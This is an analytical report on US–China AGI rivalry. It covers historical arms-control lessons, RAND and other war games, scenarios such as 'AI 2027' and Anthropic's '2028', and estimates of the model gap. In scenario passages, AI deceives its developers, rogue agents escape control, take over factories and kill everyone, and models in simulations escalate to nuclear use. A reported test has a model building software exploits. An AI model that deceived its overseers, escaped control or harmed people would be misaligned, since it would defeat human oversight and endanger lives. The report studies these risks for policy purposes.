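In 1946 the United States offered, on conditions, to give up its monopoly on atomic weapons. A March report for the State Department, written largely by a group around the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could help make a bomb. The group thought inspections would not be enough if states kept these facilities. It also wanted to spread the authority's plants among several countries, so that no state would hold all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

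Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had appointed as negotiator, presented a tougher version at the United Nations on 14 June. He wanted swift punishment for violators and no Security Council veto to protect them. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse, with states banning atomic weapons and destroying them within three months, working out the controls afterwards, and keeping the veto. Neither side moved much in the next six months, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission backed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan had no chance of being adopted, because Moscow could veto it in the Security Council.

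Baruch spent much of his effort trying to remove the Security Council veto over punishments for treaty violations, but the veto hardly mattered. As Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace pointed out, if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war whether or not the Council agreed.

The order of the steps was a much harder problem. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have begun by opening its resources to a survey, while the United States kept its bombs until the last stage. Wallace said Moscow had only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

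When an agreement takes effect in stages, one side can stop halfway and keep what it has gained. The usual remedy is for both sides to take small, matching steps. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union had no matching steps to take, because the United States would have been giving up bombs and the Soviet Union secrecy. Zaidi and Dafoe think a more equal balance of power would have made a fair exchange easier to find. That is another reason for the United States and China to negotiate before either has AGI.

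Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed Soviet targets to American bombers. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. But the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes Soviet documents showing that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, after a scientific adviser had complained that the Soviet position looked weak. He may have done so only to look reasonable. By mid-1946 the Americans were negotiating mainly for propaganda too.

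An agreement on AGI would be harder to carry out than one on atomic bombs would have been under Truman, in at least two ways. Truman's government owned every American bomb and could have handed them over, whereas private companies own America's frontier models. A country that surrendered a model could also keep a hidden copy, which is impossible with a bomb. Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, but civilian industry needs far more of them than it ever needed of uranium.

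A shared fear of losing control of AI could make agreement between the US and China easier. Stalin seems to have had no such fear about the atomic bomb. But governments would have to believe in the danger of AI before seeing it, whereas by 1946 everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima.

### Racing a rival who is not racing

The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Europe feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and German physicists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction.

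In November 1944, American investigators read captured papers in Strasbourg and learned that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project continued anyway. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left because the German threat no longer justified the work, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered two months before the first test, and the United States used the bomb against Japan.

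The original decision to race Germany for the atomic bomb was still reasonable. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute points out that the war would surely have gone differently if Germany had built the bomb first. In 1941 nobody in Washington could have known how little Germany would achieve, and even a small chance of Hitler having the only atomic bomb was worth a great deal of money to avoid. But the project continued after the German threat had disappeared, and it helped to set off a second race, against the Soviet Union. Roggeveen is less sure that coming second, or even third or fourth, made as much difference in the Cold War.

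Americans made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles between 1957 and 1961. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, then boasted that his country was mass-producing the missiles. Many Americans came to believe that a "missile gap" was growing in the Soviet Union's favour.

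The table compares estimates of how many of these missiles the Soviet Union had, or would have, in 1961. Bird and Bird reproduce the 1960 figures in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. The September 1961 figures come from the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), and the last row comes from a later estimate in the State Department archive.

| Source of the estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles in 1961 |
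|---|---|
| US Air Force, 1960 | about 200 |
| US Army and Navy, 1960 | about 50 |
| US Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 launchers |
| Joint intelligence estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| Later finding | 4 launchers at one site |

Soviet secrecy and Khrushchev's boasts partly explain why the United States overestimated the Soviet missile force. Self-interest probably explains some of the rest, because the air force made the highest estimates and stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat. Some of its arguments were also poor. In September 1961 it cited Moscow's aggressive foreign policy as evidence that the Soviet Union had many missiles, although a country might also act aggressively to hide that it had few. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) says that the intelligence estimates contributed to the crisis but didn't cause it, and blames the impression that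 sudden Soviet progress made on everyone.

Satellites settled the question of whether the Soviet Union was ahead of America in missiles. The first successful spy satellite, in August 1960, photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights combined, but it could not rule out missiles in the places it had missed. Definitive proof came only with a satellite mission in late 1961, according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*. The Soviet Union had found its first missile too cumbersome and was waiting for a better one. By the time of the 1961 mission, America had started or accelerated about a dozen weapons programmes and was well ahead.

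People who think China is not racing to AGI can fairly cite both cases. But American officials don't always exaggerate what their rivals are doing. They had earlier underestimated Soviet progress on the atomic bomb.

An AGI gap would be harder to disprove than the missile gap, because satellites can't photograph a model's abilities. Reassuring evidence would also go out of date faster. The Soviet Union needed 18 months to two years to build a missile site, so a photograph of empty forest was reassuring for a long time. If a rival could make a software breakthrough and run it on chips it already had, equally good evidence might be reassuring for only a few weeks. Companies' exaggerated claims could also mislead a rival government, as Khrushchev's did.

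### Invention and spread

Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely gains the most, even if another country invented it. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, have so many uses that they can eventually change most of the economy. Most accounts of rising powers focus instead on which country led the newest industries.

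Ding's three main cases come from successive industrial revolutions. Britain pulled ahead in the first because it spread mechanisation across many industries, with the help of mechanics' institutes that taught engineering at night. In the second, Germany had brilliant chemists, but the United States adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts widely in its factories and overtook Britain. In the third, Japan led the world in consumer electronics and other new industries, and many people expected it to overtake America. Ding argues that it didn't because American firms adopted computers more widely.

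The mechanism depends on skills, because a firm gets little use from a general-purpose technology if nobody there can adapt it. A country therefore needs many competent engineers more than it needs a few geniuses. Training them and reorganising firms around the new technology takes decades. If a technology takes 20 years to spread, a six-month lead in inventing it is only a fortieth of that time. Ding concluded that the United States was better placed than China to spread AI because it had a wider base of software engineers. He thinks that American politicians worry too much about inventions leaking to China, and that keeping out Chinese students would damage the United States.

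Japan is the most useful case because the two theories predicted different results, though the outcome has other possible explanations. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a collection of reviews with a reply by Ding, includes David Kang's objection that Japan's population was too small. China has four times as many people as the United States, so it could match the size of the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's in the 1990s, compared with about 65% for China's today. This shows that Japan was a serious challenger, but not that it failed because it didn't adopt computers widely. Kang also blames Japan's refusal to reform its economy.

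Drezner makes the more practical objection that a general-purpose technology is easy to recognise after it has transformed the economy, but governments need to recognise it beforehand. Ding answers that researchers can get some idea by counting how many different fields mention a technology in their patents. The objection is weaker for AI than it used to be, since more than a billion people already use AI for all kinds of work.

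Ding's theory could fail for AGI because AGI could itself supply the skills the theory relies on. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might be unique, because it can replace workers quickly and spread by replicating itself. All of Ding's cases involved machines that people had to learn to use. A firm without engineers could use AGI as its engineers, and AGI could also teach the staff and redesign the business. Chips and electricity might then limit a country more than its universities do. Managers, customers and regulators would still take time to change their habits, so the spread would not be instant, but it could take years rather than decades.

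Ding's theory is about long-run economic power. If AI develops like electricity, the theory is a good guide to which country will be richer in 2050. It is of little use for judging the danger of a sudden military advantage, because a state might use a short lead in AGI for a cyberattack long before most firms had adopted the technology.

### Limits that held and limits that failed

Governments have often found it easier to agree on how to behave than on what to give up. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long letter from Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link between their capitals, known as the "hotline". During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged American ship and were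 not joining the war.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 dealt with American and Soviet warships that had been colliding and staging mock attacks on each other. The two navies agreed to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and stop aiming guns and missiles at each other's ships. Officers met every year to go through complaints. Soviet ships still deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988, but historians generally credit the agreement with making dangerous encounters rarer, and it lasted through the worst years of the late Cold War.

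The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, banned a whole class of weapons but provided for no inspections. The United States had already renounced its own programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention, then secretly expanded its programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. Western governments began to grasp the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted that the programme had existed in 1992.

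Neither side had much reason to cheat on the first two agreements. A captain who aimed a missile at an American ship gained little, and the Americans saw it at once. A secret weapons laboratory, however, offered a possible military advantage and looked like a vaccine factory from outside.

AI resembles biological weapons more than warships, since its peaceful and dangerous uses overlap and developing it need not involve a visible test. Some contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues consider traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI for such reasons, and one proposal is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. The data centres that train frontier models are easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory, but a finished model is easier to hide than anthrax. The Soviet Union gained no decisive advantage from nearly two decades of cheating on the Biological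 Weapons Convention, whereas a country that secretly built a self-improving AI might gain one before anybody found out.

Even the easy agreements would need changes. The hotline connected two governments that controlled their own weapons, and the naval agreement covered officers who had to follow orders. If an AI system caused an international incident, a private company might be the first to know and might prefer to keep quiet. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing would be much more useful if companies had to report such incidents to their own governments. It would also have to cover accidents like the one in Sverdlovsk, where the victims were Soviet citizens.

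### Which lessons recur

Governments have repeatedly misjudged secretive rivals. The United States overestimated the German atomic bomb program and the Soviet missile force, and underestimated the Soviet atomic bomb and biological weapons programs. Because the errors went in both directions, they are no guide to whether Washington is now exaggerating China's interest in AGI. They are a reason to spend money on finding out, and to distrust estimates from people whose budgets depend on the answer.

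At least two US weapons programmes continued after their original justification had gone. The Manhattan Project carried on after Germany had dropped out of the race, and the United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles after learning that the missile gap was in its favour. An American AGI project would probably also continue if the United States discovered that China was not racing.

Verifying compliance was the main difficulty in both attempts to ban a weapon outright, but it doesn't always prevent an agreement. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile launchers without inspectors on the ground, because by then they could count the launchers by satellite. That agreement is a reason to look for something about AI that outsiders can count.

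Other lessons rest on much less evidence. Only the United States has had a nuclear monopoly, and it had few bombs and a tired public, and badly misjudged how long its lead would last. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is close to a single observation, which one large shock could have changed. The claim that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it rests on three main cases, but only Japan's clearly tests it against the theory that invention matters more. Apart from the German project and Ding's industrial revolutions, all these cases involve the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, so even the lessons that recur have less independent support than the number of cases suggests.

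## Crisis exercises, war games and scenarios

No government has yet faced a rival with AGI, so researchers have begun to simulate this situation. In a tabletop exercise, a dozen or so people play officials, hear about an alarming event and argue about what to do. The organisers then tell them how the crisis has developed, and they argue again. The organisers get a record of how informed people reason once they accept the premise, though the exercise can't show what would really happen.

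*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points out that there have been no nuclear wars between states to study. Records of play can at least show researchers which intelligence reports people discount, or whether working in a team makes them more aggressive. The paper separates games that teach from games that answer a question. Most AGI games do a bit of both, so their results call for some caution. A game built to make players worry about a danger will tend to produce that danger often, so its frequency in play is poor evidence of how likely it is.

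### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND has run a long series of these exercises. It adapted the format from its earlier work on nuclear proliferation and, as RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes, on computer attacks during an imagined conflict with Iran. Ten to 16 players usually act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players complete two turns in two hours, without preparation. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. Afterwards, RAND analysts search the notes for the judgments that divided the players and the capabilities and plans they wished were already in place.

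By October 2025 the team had run 52 exercises on nine scenarios, according to RAND's Rich Girven. They totaled more than 1,400 hours of play and averaged about 13 players a session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number in the hundreds.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains RAND's choice of crises by arguing that American policy on AGI will more likely develop through particular incidents than through rules made in advance. That may be right, but the crisis format assumes it. If AGI emerges gradually, as CNAS thinks it might, there will be no "day after" and perhaps no emergency meeting.

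### Two Moonshots

In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company announces that it has passed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks Washington for direct support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the exercise, which would have involved fewer than a hundred players in total at RAND's usual group size.

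The players first had to decide whether to believe the claims they heard about AGI. The 12-month deadline might have been a boast, and a company that wants public money has a reason to announce AGI early. Players wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself, and to have a framework for working with AI companies before it needed one. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation to help American labs, and also discussed giving the labs access to sensitive or even classified data.

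The players disagreed most about the value of reaching AGI first. Those who thought AGI gives a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players' views on this also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed America up. Those who worried most about safety were prepared to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

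The players weighed much the same things as RAND's mathematical model of the race, in which the choice depends on the value of coming first and the dangers of haste. This mildly supports the model. It doesn't show which players were right, because they arrived with their beliefs about AGI and nothing in the two hours could test them. Those beliefs may not even have caused the recommendations, since someone who already favours confrontation might find it easier to believe in a first-mover advantage. RAND could find out by telling half the groups that a lead would last and the other half that it would not, but its exercises have no control groups of this kind.

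Two Moonshots also assumes that China has a Manhattan-style AGI project, though experts on China disagree about whether it does. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of one, but players hear of one from their own intelligence agencies in the first few minutes. The players' advice is therefore about what Washington should do if China races, and gives no reason to think that China will. Nobody plays Beijing either, so a group that recommends an American crash programme never has to deal with the Chinese response, which is the central problem in every formal model of the race.

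RAND has also run a scenario called Cyber Surprise, in which China fields a superior AI for cyber operations. Washington starts in a worse position than in Two Moonshots because China already leads in one field. Breakwater, a 2026 RAND simulation, deals with instability in the rivalry itself.

### Robot Insurgency

The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The players don't know who did it. A week later in the story, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are now spreading around the world and taking over factories.

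The players' advice depended almost entirely on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They realised that Washington could hardly mobilise against Beijing while asking for its help, so players in all four runs wanted better ways to trace an attack. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

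An AI accident and an attack by a rival could look the same for several days, yet they call for nearly opposite policies. A hotline between the two capitals would help only if Washington believed Beijing's denial. The finding that the two events could be confused is one of the most useful in the series, and it holds even if many of the story's details are doubtful, because it doesn't depend on what the AI does next.

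Smith and colleagues are more open than most about who played. The 50 players across the four runs were 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Nine of the 12 players in one group were junior analysts. The organisers changed the scenario slightly between runs and deliberately emphasised loss of control. Some of the funding came from philanthropists such as Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, who also support work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings.

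*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of a later and much bigger exercise, with 119 players. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases an AI-designed virus, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players couldn't agree on whether AI had transformed the biological threat or merely increased it, or on whether to restrict AI models or go after the people misusing them. Their highest priority was better surveillance for new diseases, which would help no matter who had made the virus.

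### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a game that grew out of role-playing exercises at Oxford and Cambridge. Two teams play governments, typically the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses two policy actions and divides up its research effort without knowing what the others are doing. Teams can also keep their choices secret. A facilitator then decides the outcomes. Each team has its own victory conditions, and in some endings every team loses.

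*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Companies emphasised safety to governments but often neglected it in private. Teams usually divided into an American and a Chinese bloc, and stealing models or research secrets was one of the most common moves. Taiwan came up often, and interruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development but did not stop it. Agreements to slow down were hard to reach, and teams often deceived each other after making them. Yet the games that ended well nearly always involved coordination between competitors.

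Teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, which counts against the theory that whoever gets there first gains a decisive advantage. When one bloc was clearly losing, it often used force to stop the other from deploying its AI, as theories of the commitment problem would predict.

The rules may have produced both patterns. Research in the game advances through a fixed series of levels, so teams can easily reach the top one together. A player risks nothing by starting a war and has little reason to be patient in a game that ends by the evening. The facilitators decided what happened when a team nationalised a company or built an unsafe AI, and the same three people helped design the game and write the paper. They recorded events for only 17 of the 43 games.

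The players were also unusual. In at least 25 games, most of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to. All five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism movement, and many of its members work on risks from AI. The players were therefore better informed about AI than most officials, and probably quicker to think of catastrophe.

Running the games made the facilitators more worried about a war over AI, and more willing to accept that China might "win" if an agreement guaranteed the independence of Western states. This conclusion comes from long reflection by three people, and the games could not establish it. In particular, a game cannot show whether a victorious Chinese government would keep such an agreement.

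### Who plays Beijing

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in their games China was generally more consistent and rational than the United States in trying to reduce risk, partly because American elections kept disrupting policy. But 21 of the games took place in Britain, seven in the United States, eight entirely online and none in China, so the finding may reflect how Western players imagine the Chinese government. The facilitators noticed that Americans had trouble switching from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one, so there is little reason to trust their portrayal of a Chinese leader.

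A common weakness of American games is that Americans play the Chinese side. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, the Vox journalist Joshua Keating (2026) describes playing a senior Chinese general in a game at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The Chinese side thought it was being careful, but an AI-enabled weapon malfunctioned and killed Americans, and the two countries came close to war. The malfunction was scripted, so the game can't show how likely one is. It gives some idea of how fast a crisis could grow afterwards, at least among American players.

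*Red Kraken* describes a game about a 2027 Taiwan crisis that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, ran in July 2026. Members of Congress played the US government, and an AI agent played the Chinese government. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software. The members of Congress spread their defences widely, while the agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. It then moved on to the software that the Americans had left exposed.

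CSIS concluded that a trained agent can mimic Beijing effectively, but no one from Beijing was there to judge its accuracy. Panda and Reddie argue that games played by AI models provide information about the models, not about people. They discuss experiments by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, in which frontier models playing each other in simulated nuclear crises used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. Panda and Reddie suspect the models had learned from strategic literature that is full of threats but offers little advice on backing down. An agent trained on past cyberattacks has a similar problem, because the record contains the attacks Chinese leaders approved but not the ones they rejected.

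No published AGI exercise appears to have included Chinese officials. RAND's *Stabilizing US China Rivalry* brought American and Chinese scholars together to look for ways to calm the rivalry over Taiwan, the South China Sea, and science and technology, but as joint research rather than a game. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, so participation is widening, but only among America's allies.

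A game with both sides present could test whether Chinese officials interpret an American move as Washington intended, which no all-American game can do. Separate games in each country would also help. *Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative* explains that the Hoover Institution already shares designs and data so that others can repeat its games. A Chinese university could run Two Moonshots with the roles reversed, so that the players hear of an American crash programme. If those players also recommended racing whenever they believed in a first-mover advantage, the result would seem much less peculiar to Washington.

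### RAND's eight worlds

A written scenario is an argument in the form of a story. The writer has to decide what happens at each step, which can expose a gap in the argument that a summary would hide. But adding events makes the story more convincing and less likely to come true, because each of them has to happen.

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), written for RAND, describes eight scenarios that differ in who gains from AGI and in whether its development is concentrated in one place or spread among several actors. The team drafted the scenarios from the existing literature, tested them in 26 expert interviews and then revised them.

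| Outcome | Several actors develop AGI | One actor develops AGI |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its rivals gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In the scenario called The New '90s, the United States is far ahead of everyone else, as it was after the collapse of the Soviet Union. In Cold War 2, AGI development is spread among several actors and America's rivals benefit, especially China. Whether development stays concentrated or spreads depends largely on secrecy and copying. If an American company built AGI first and China stole it within weeks, development would no longer be concentrated, whatever Washington had planned.

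Pavel and colleagues chose these worlds for the size of their effects rather than their probability, so the share in which America gains power, two of the eight, does not indicate its chances. They also assumed from the start that AGI would transform the world, and their experts came mainly from AI. As a result, the table has no row in which AGI changes little. It also has no row in which America and its rivals both gain, although any agreement between them would aim for that outcome.

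### "AI 2027" and its sequel

The best-known scenario is "AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with several colleagues, and they called themselves "highly uncertain". According to the introduction to a podcast interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), millions of people have read it, including Vice President Vance.

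In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses its AI to automate AI research. China steals one of its models and stays only months behind. Then OpenBrain's staff find signs that their newest system is deceiving them, and a small committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to slow down. The story splits into two endings at this point.

In the first ending, the committee carries on because China is so close. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* recounts how AI agents then build ever smarter versions of themselves and kill everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres. In the second, the government pools American compute at OpenBrain and brings in outside researchers. They return to designs that reason in words people can read, which makes deception easier to catch. TBPN Digest's *AI 2027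 scenario* (2025) describes the result as a superintelligence aligned with the committee. China's superintelligence is weaker and is not aligned with its makers' aims, and the United States offers China resources in space in return for cooperation. This ending is happier, but it leaves a handful of Americans in control of the most powerful technology ever built.

Three assumptions do most of the work:

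- **Automated research leads to superintelligence within months.** If it took ten years, no committee would have to settle the question in one meeting.
- **China stays close behind by theft.** With better security, OpenBrain could slow down without much fear of losing.
- **A few months of extra care are enough to make the AI safe.** If they were not, the second ending would turn into something like the first.

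The third assumption deserves the most suspicion, because without it nobody in the story survives. Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead also depends on it.

The AI 2027 team has since moved its dates both later and earlier. After it published a new forecasting model at the end of 2025, the Irish Examiner reported that the team now expected superintelligence in 2034. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complained of substantial errors in the press coverage, though Kokotajlo accepted that progress had been somewhat slower than in the story. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought the dates forward again. Kokotajlo's median estimate for AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened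 the team's forecasts slightly more, so the claim that the group has given up on fast progress is out of date. The scenario's endings depend on how fast progress is once AI does the research and how close China is at the time, and hardly at all on the year.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a sequel, *AI 2040*, which it describes as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan relies on a "verified slowdown", in which several companies in several countries develop AI slowly. The change would still be drastic, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

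In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that verification doesn't determine which country ends up ahead. The plan in "AI 2040" attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved a large American lead would look to Beijing like containment. The objection is serious, but it assumes that both governments care mainly about their relative position. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that none of the default paths through superintelligence are safe. A government that believed this would give up a good deal of relative power to avoid them, provided it trusted its rival. The happy ending of "AI 2040" therefore depends on both governments coming to believe in the danger at about the same time, before a disaster convinces them.

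### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, gives nearly the opposite advice. The company expects transformative AI by 2028 and describes two worlds that could exist by then. In one, Washington has tightened chip controls, stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models and promoted American AI abroad. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. In the other, Washington has failed to act. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up for the gap by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces and by selling cheap systems to poorer countries.

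The argument rests on compute. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic thinks Chinese labs keep up by smuggling chips, using data centres abroad and distilling American models, all of which Washington could make harder. It also expects a lead in compute to grow, because a lab with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms. So the first scenario assumes that controls can close most of the loopholes and that China can't find another way round them.

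Like Aschenbrenner, Anthropic argues for a lead partly for safety reasons. It thinks a big lead would give democracies time to set rules and would make China more willing to cooperate.

Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in these policies. It sells frontier models, and Chinese labs sell cheaper alternatives. A ban on distillation would protect its products from copying, and export promotion would enlarge its market. Chip controls would mostly reduce other companies' sales. This interest doesn't make its argument wrong, and its fear that AI could let an authoritarian government repress people without human enforcers is reasonable. But the interest is a good reason to look at what the two scenarios leave out.

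In both scenarios, good policy produces a big lead and bad policy a small one. Neither includes a case where Washington tightens the controls and China catches up anyway, or where Washington relaxes them and stays ahead. More surprisingly, neither includes a case where an American company with a two-year lead loses control of its own AI.

The most doubtful claim is that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression. It might do so once America had it, but a Chinese government that expected to fall two years behind, and then further, would face the commitment problem and might turn to sabotage, as in MAIM, before the gap opened. It is unclear whether China would be easiest to deal with when it was weakest, and Zaidi and Dafoe drew the opposite lesson from 1946. Anthropic also expects governments to field new military capabilities in "weeks, not years", which is hard to reconcile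 with Graylin's account that American certification takes more than 12 months.

Other writers have different priorities, though they are not replying directly to Anthropic. The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend would be useful in both of Anthropic's scenarios, while Anthropic's advice is meant to prevent the second. A publication from Tsinghua CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University, argues that talk of an "AI race" makes it politically hard to propose cooperation without seeming to give up an advantage. It recommends small practical steps to build trust instead of a grand bargain. Anthropic also dislikes the word "race", because it thinks the competition has no finish line, but this distinction is unlikely to reassure Chinese officials much because Anthropic's paper also proposes keeping China one to two years behind.

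## Measurements of the gap and of the effect of chip controls

In Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, the United States is either one to two years ahead of China or only a few months ahead. Estimates of the gap in 2026 differ by about as much, depending on what is measured. Chinese models are several months behind American ones, and China's computing power is roughly two or three years behind. China is ahead in electricity generation, producing more than twice as much as the United States.

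### How far behind Chinese models are

The longest-running estimate used here comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. Its Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one score. From 2023 to about December 2025, every model at the top of the index was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

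The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and Epoch AI found in May 2026 that they had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. This is an imperfect measure of the gap between the countries, because some Chinese companies keep their models closed, and those models might be better.

Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and between 10% and 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had just ranked first in the world as a coding agent. In October, China Daily, a state newspaper, put the gap at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

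Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of test matters. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released it on 16 July 2026 and claimed it was comparable to the best American models. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), the council's Chris McGuire called it probably the most capable Chinese model. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that some analysts thought it could cut the American lead to weeks.

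A week after Kimi K3's release, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). One of their tests gives a model a known software flaw and measures whether it can build a complete working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

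Hacking is a narrow skill, and Moonshot may have put less effort into it than American companies did. CAISI is also part of the US government, which could bias the result, though the British institute's involvement makes that less likely. A model that trails badly can still be dangerous. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that another Chinese open-weight model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

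### Why the estimates differ

Even a lag in months has no single definition. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that companies release models only every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. If the best American model scores 150 in January and 160 in July, and a Chinese model reaches 155 in December, the Chinese model is five months behind the first American model to beat it and 11 months behind the last one it beats. scaling01 prefers to draw a line through the American scores, which gives a lag of eight months.

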